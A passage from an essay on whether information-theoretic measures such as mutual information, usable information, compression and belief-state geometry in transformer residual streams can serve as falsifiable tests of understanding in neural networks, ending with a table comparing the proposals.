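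Someone who doesn't need a guarantee can subtract one estimated entropy from another. McAllester and Stratos tried this on artificial data with a mutual information of 106 nats and got 104, while six other methods gave between 5 and 62. They got 55 bits for pairs of English and German translations and −2.6 for shuffled pairs. True mutual information can't be negative, but −2.6 is close enough to zero for the control to be useful. Researchers could use such estimates to test a ranking of models, as long as they don't present the estimates as guaranteed amounts.

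Usable information mostly avoids the problem because it depends on how well a stated family of predictors performs, not on the best possible prediction. A million samples are enough to estimate a particular predictor's average surprisal.

### Tautologies and independent judges

Even an accurate measurement can't show that the measured quantity is understanding unless there is another way to find out whether a system understands. In *Bhatt Conjectures*, Bhatt (2025) openly does without such a check and calls the paper's own benchmarks tautologies. By Bhatt's definition, a system understands a subject if and only if it can recover the truth of every proposition about the subject from any faithful version of that proposition, such as a sentence, a diagram or Braille. It must also do this with material unlike its training data and answer new questions that follow from the proposition.

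Bhatt argues that the definitions need no proof and that the only question is whether a given system meets them. That is a real question, but a finite number of test answers could only show that a system fails to meet them. The definition covers every proposition, so a single wrong answer would be enough to show failure, and even chemists would not count as understanding chemistry.

No result could show that Bhatt had defined the wrong thing. If a system met the definition and people still denied that it understood, Bhatt could answer that it understands by definition. The paper's conclusion calls the benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient". This contradicts the "if and only if", but it would make the benchmarks easier to refute. A person who understood a subject but failed the benchmark would then be a counterexample, but we would need another way to tell that they understood it.

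For a network, the other way to test understanding might be a set of questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who hasn't seen the measurements could write the questions and mark the answers.

### Can behaviour be the judge?

Judging by behaviour also has a problem, which Kleiner and Hoel (2020) describe for theories of consciousness in *Falsification and consciousness*. Such a theory predicts what a system experiences from its internal workings, and experimenters check the prediction against the experience they infer from what the system reports or does. If the workings can vary while the reports stay the same, the system could be replaced by one that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. The experimenters would infer the same experience for both systems, so if that inference is right, the theory is wrong about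 at least one of them. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if workings and reports are fully independent, either every such inference is wrong or the theory is already false.

A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on the reports. But then no experiment can change the predictions while the reports stay the same, so the theory is either false from the start or impossible to refute experimentally.

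The same construction works against some measures of understanding. Adding 10,000 bits of code that never runs to EQUATION, the 200-bit program that calculates how far an object falls, makes it 51 times as long but changes none of its answers. If a measure equates understanding with having a short description, it will give the two versions different scores, so its results must conflict with those of a test based only on answers for at least one version.

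A defender could instead use the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers. That length depends only on the answers, so looking inside the system would add nothing. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, makes this argument about theories of consciousness in general. Hoel also notes that one can widen a simple network until it is in effect a lookup table, or narrow it again, without changing its outputs. Compression can therefore vary while behaviour stays the same.

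From this Hoel concludes that language models aren't conscious. Any theory that counted them as conscious would either be refuted by a substitute, such as a lookup table, or be trivial, which for Hoel means that its predictions always change together with behaviour. Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) responds to the original argument by claiming that no such substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which explain consciousness by what a system does.

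A parallel disproof of understanding would have to assume that understanding is more than an ability. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists only in passing enough new tests, so a definition based on behaviour isn't a failed theory, and whether a particular system passes remains an open question.

The dilemma also doesn't apply to narrower claims. Suppose someone claims that, among transformers trained on the same text, those with more usable information answer more counterfactual questions. A padded program is irrelevant to this claim because it isn't a transformer, but transformers with plenty of usable information and poor answers would refute it. Kleiner and Hoel reject a similar restriction to humans in consciousness research because it would rule out the behaviour of animals and machines as evidence. The restriction is less of a problem here, since researchers can repeat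 the test on other kinds of network.

Kleiner and Hoel use temperature to explain why other sciences avoid the dilemma. Physicists can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and temperature with a thermometer, so a theory that relates the two can fail. Consciousness has no equivalent of the thermometer, because the same physical system produces both the internal data and the report. For understanding, questions about new cases come closer to one, because handling new cases is part of understanding on most accounts, whereas saying "I'm in pain" is only evidence of pain.

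### Counting the risk in bits

Even testable claims differ in how much they risk. Balduzzi (2011), in *Information, learning and falsification*, proposes counting this in bits. With n yes-or-no observations there are 2ⁿ possible results, and if a theory can accommodate R of them, its falsifiability is

n − log₂ R

For example, a network might answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The claim that it gets at least 50 right is consistent with slightly more than half of all possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so the claim's risk is only 0.9 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction). The claim that it gets at least 90 right is consistent with about 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns, so its risk is 56 bits.

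In a later paper, Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, links falsifiability to prediction. Here a theory is a set of rules for labelling data, and its "soft" falsifiability is twice the average error of its best-fitting rule over all possible labels. Balduzzi proves that

predictive risk ≤ 1 − falsifiability

Predictive risk is how much worse a rule chosen using past data performs on new data than the theory's best rule in hindsight. A theory that can fit any labels has a falsifiability of 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its predictions.

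High falsifiability doesn't make a theory accurate. A theory with a single fixed rule gets half the labels wrong on average, so its falsifiability is 1. Its predictive risk is zero, even if the rule is always mistaken, because there is no choice of rule to get wrong. Counting the patterns a theory rules out also ignores what people already expected. Predicting the next 100 sunrises rules out as many patterns as predicting 100 coin tosses, but it is less impressive because people already expect the sun to rise.

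### Predicting the shape of a network's states

One group of researchers made a claim about internal states that could easily have failed. In 2022, Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai, in *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon*, had proposed that an agent understands some data if it has a compressed program that can simulate both the pattern and the randomness in it. Their example is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. They argue that prediction alone isn't understanding, since someone who always calls tails does as well as possible on a fair coin but has the wrong model of it. (That works against accuracy as a measure, but not against surprisal, which is infinite when someone certain of tails sees heads.)

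Even an observer who knows how this sequence works has to find out where in the cycle it is. Before the observer sees any digits, the three positions are equally likely. If the first digit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that came up 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now believes the next digit will be random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is also a 1, it must have been the random one, so the observer is certain that a 0 comes next.

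These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If η lists them and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing symbol x and moving from each hidden position to each other one, then the new belief state after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would represent these belief states. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the symbols A, B and C. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the possible points form a fractal. They predicted that a linear map from the transformer's internal states to the triangle would reproduce that fractal.

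Linear regression found a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-number states that closely resembled the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't a product of the architecture or the random starting values. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

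Mess3 has one weakness as a test. Its belief states can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities by a linear formula, so it can't distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only the probabilities it was trained to output. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

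A transformer could have predicted perfectly and still failed this test, since someone had built one by hand that solves the second process without representing the belief states linearly. A transformer's states almost always identify its input and so contain the information needed to work out the belief state. The risky part of the prediction was that a linear map could recover the belief state from them.

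However, the researchers' theory doesn't specify where in the transformer the belief states should be. For the second process, they found the geometry only after they joined the states from all layers together, but its absence from each single layer didn't count against the theory. A prediction that it would appear in the final layer alone would have been wrong. They also didn't test whether the transformer uses the belief states.

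Later work made the theory more specific. An ideal observer updates beliefs one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes many positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how this difference should distort the geometry of the transformer's states for Mess3, and also predicts its attention patterns.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models on 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each model received sequences of 20,000 letters without further training. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random belief states did extremely badly.

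In Qwen3.5-9B, each state consists of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers fitted each probe on 1,000 positions. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, so success on those 1,000 positions would not have tested the claim. The researchers scored the probes on 4,000 held-out positions, where they could have failed. Testing on separate stretches of text or new sequences gave similar results, except for some versions of one kind of process.

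Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use the information that the probes read. When they replaced that part of the model's state with the correct belief state, the model predicted about as well as before. Replacing it with an unrelated belief state made predictions much worse. This is better evidence than the probes alone, because Qwen's predictions were typically only about as good as those of a rule that uses the last three to five letters. Some results were weaker in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. The researchers chose processes that the models predict well, so the results don't show how common such representations are.

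These processes are all artificial. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures exist for the hidden variables of natural language, such as what a passage refers to. Shai and colleagues point out that an ideal observer of English would have too many possible hidden states for a network to represent in full, and that nobody could calculate the correct beliefs. The theory therefore makes no exact prediction about English that an experiment could refute.

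The experiments also test only whether networks represent ideal beliefs, not whether doing so is understanding. Researchers could test the second claim by changing a process's rules and checking whether networks with more accurate belief states handle the change better.

### How the proposals compare

The table rates each proposal as a testable claim about understanding or reference. Most define what they measure reasonably well, but few check it against a separate test of understanding or reference. Conklin and colleagues do this best because they compare their ratio with benchmark scores, though it is disputed whether benchmarks are a good test.

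| Proposal | Variables, data and observer fixed? | Threshold or ranking, with controls? | Separate judge? | Measurable with realistic data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information kept about a sentence (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: ranks models, but no matched control for the extra training | Partly: similarity, clustering and classification tests | Only with assumptions about the text's entropy |
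| Predictive information per bit stored (Conklin and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: ranks 47 models | Yes: six benchmarks | Partly: for comparisons only |
| Understanding as compression (Chaitin) | Only if the claim specifies how to encode the model | No | Possible: performance on new data | Yes, for a stated code |
| Short programs for sequences (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues) | Partly: the ranking leaves out whole-number sequences | Yes: a ranking in which copies score low | No | Partly: the complexity estimates are in dispute |
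| Independent answers per bit (Choi) | No: depends on how one groups the questions | Yes: unlimited growth, with lookup tables as the contrast | Partly: what people would call intelligent | No: relies on Kolmogorov complexity |
| Randomly drawn questions (Leyton-Brown and Shoham) | Yes | Partly: a pass mark but no controls | No: passing is the definition | Yes |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, if researchers name the probes first | Partly: a baseline but no threshold | No | Yes |
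| Grounding information gain (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: mismatched scenes and random heads, but no threshold | No | Yes |
| Tautological benchmarks (Bhatt) | No: any faithful version of any proposition | No | No | No: covers every proposition |
| Belief-state geometry (Shai and colleagues) | Partly: the layers differ between processes | Yes: training checkpoints and shuffled beliefs | No | Yes, when the process is known |
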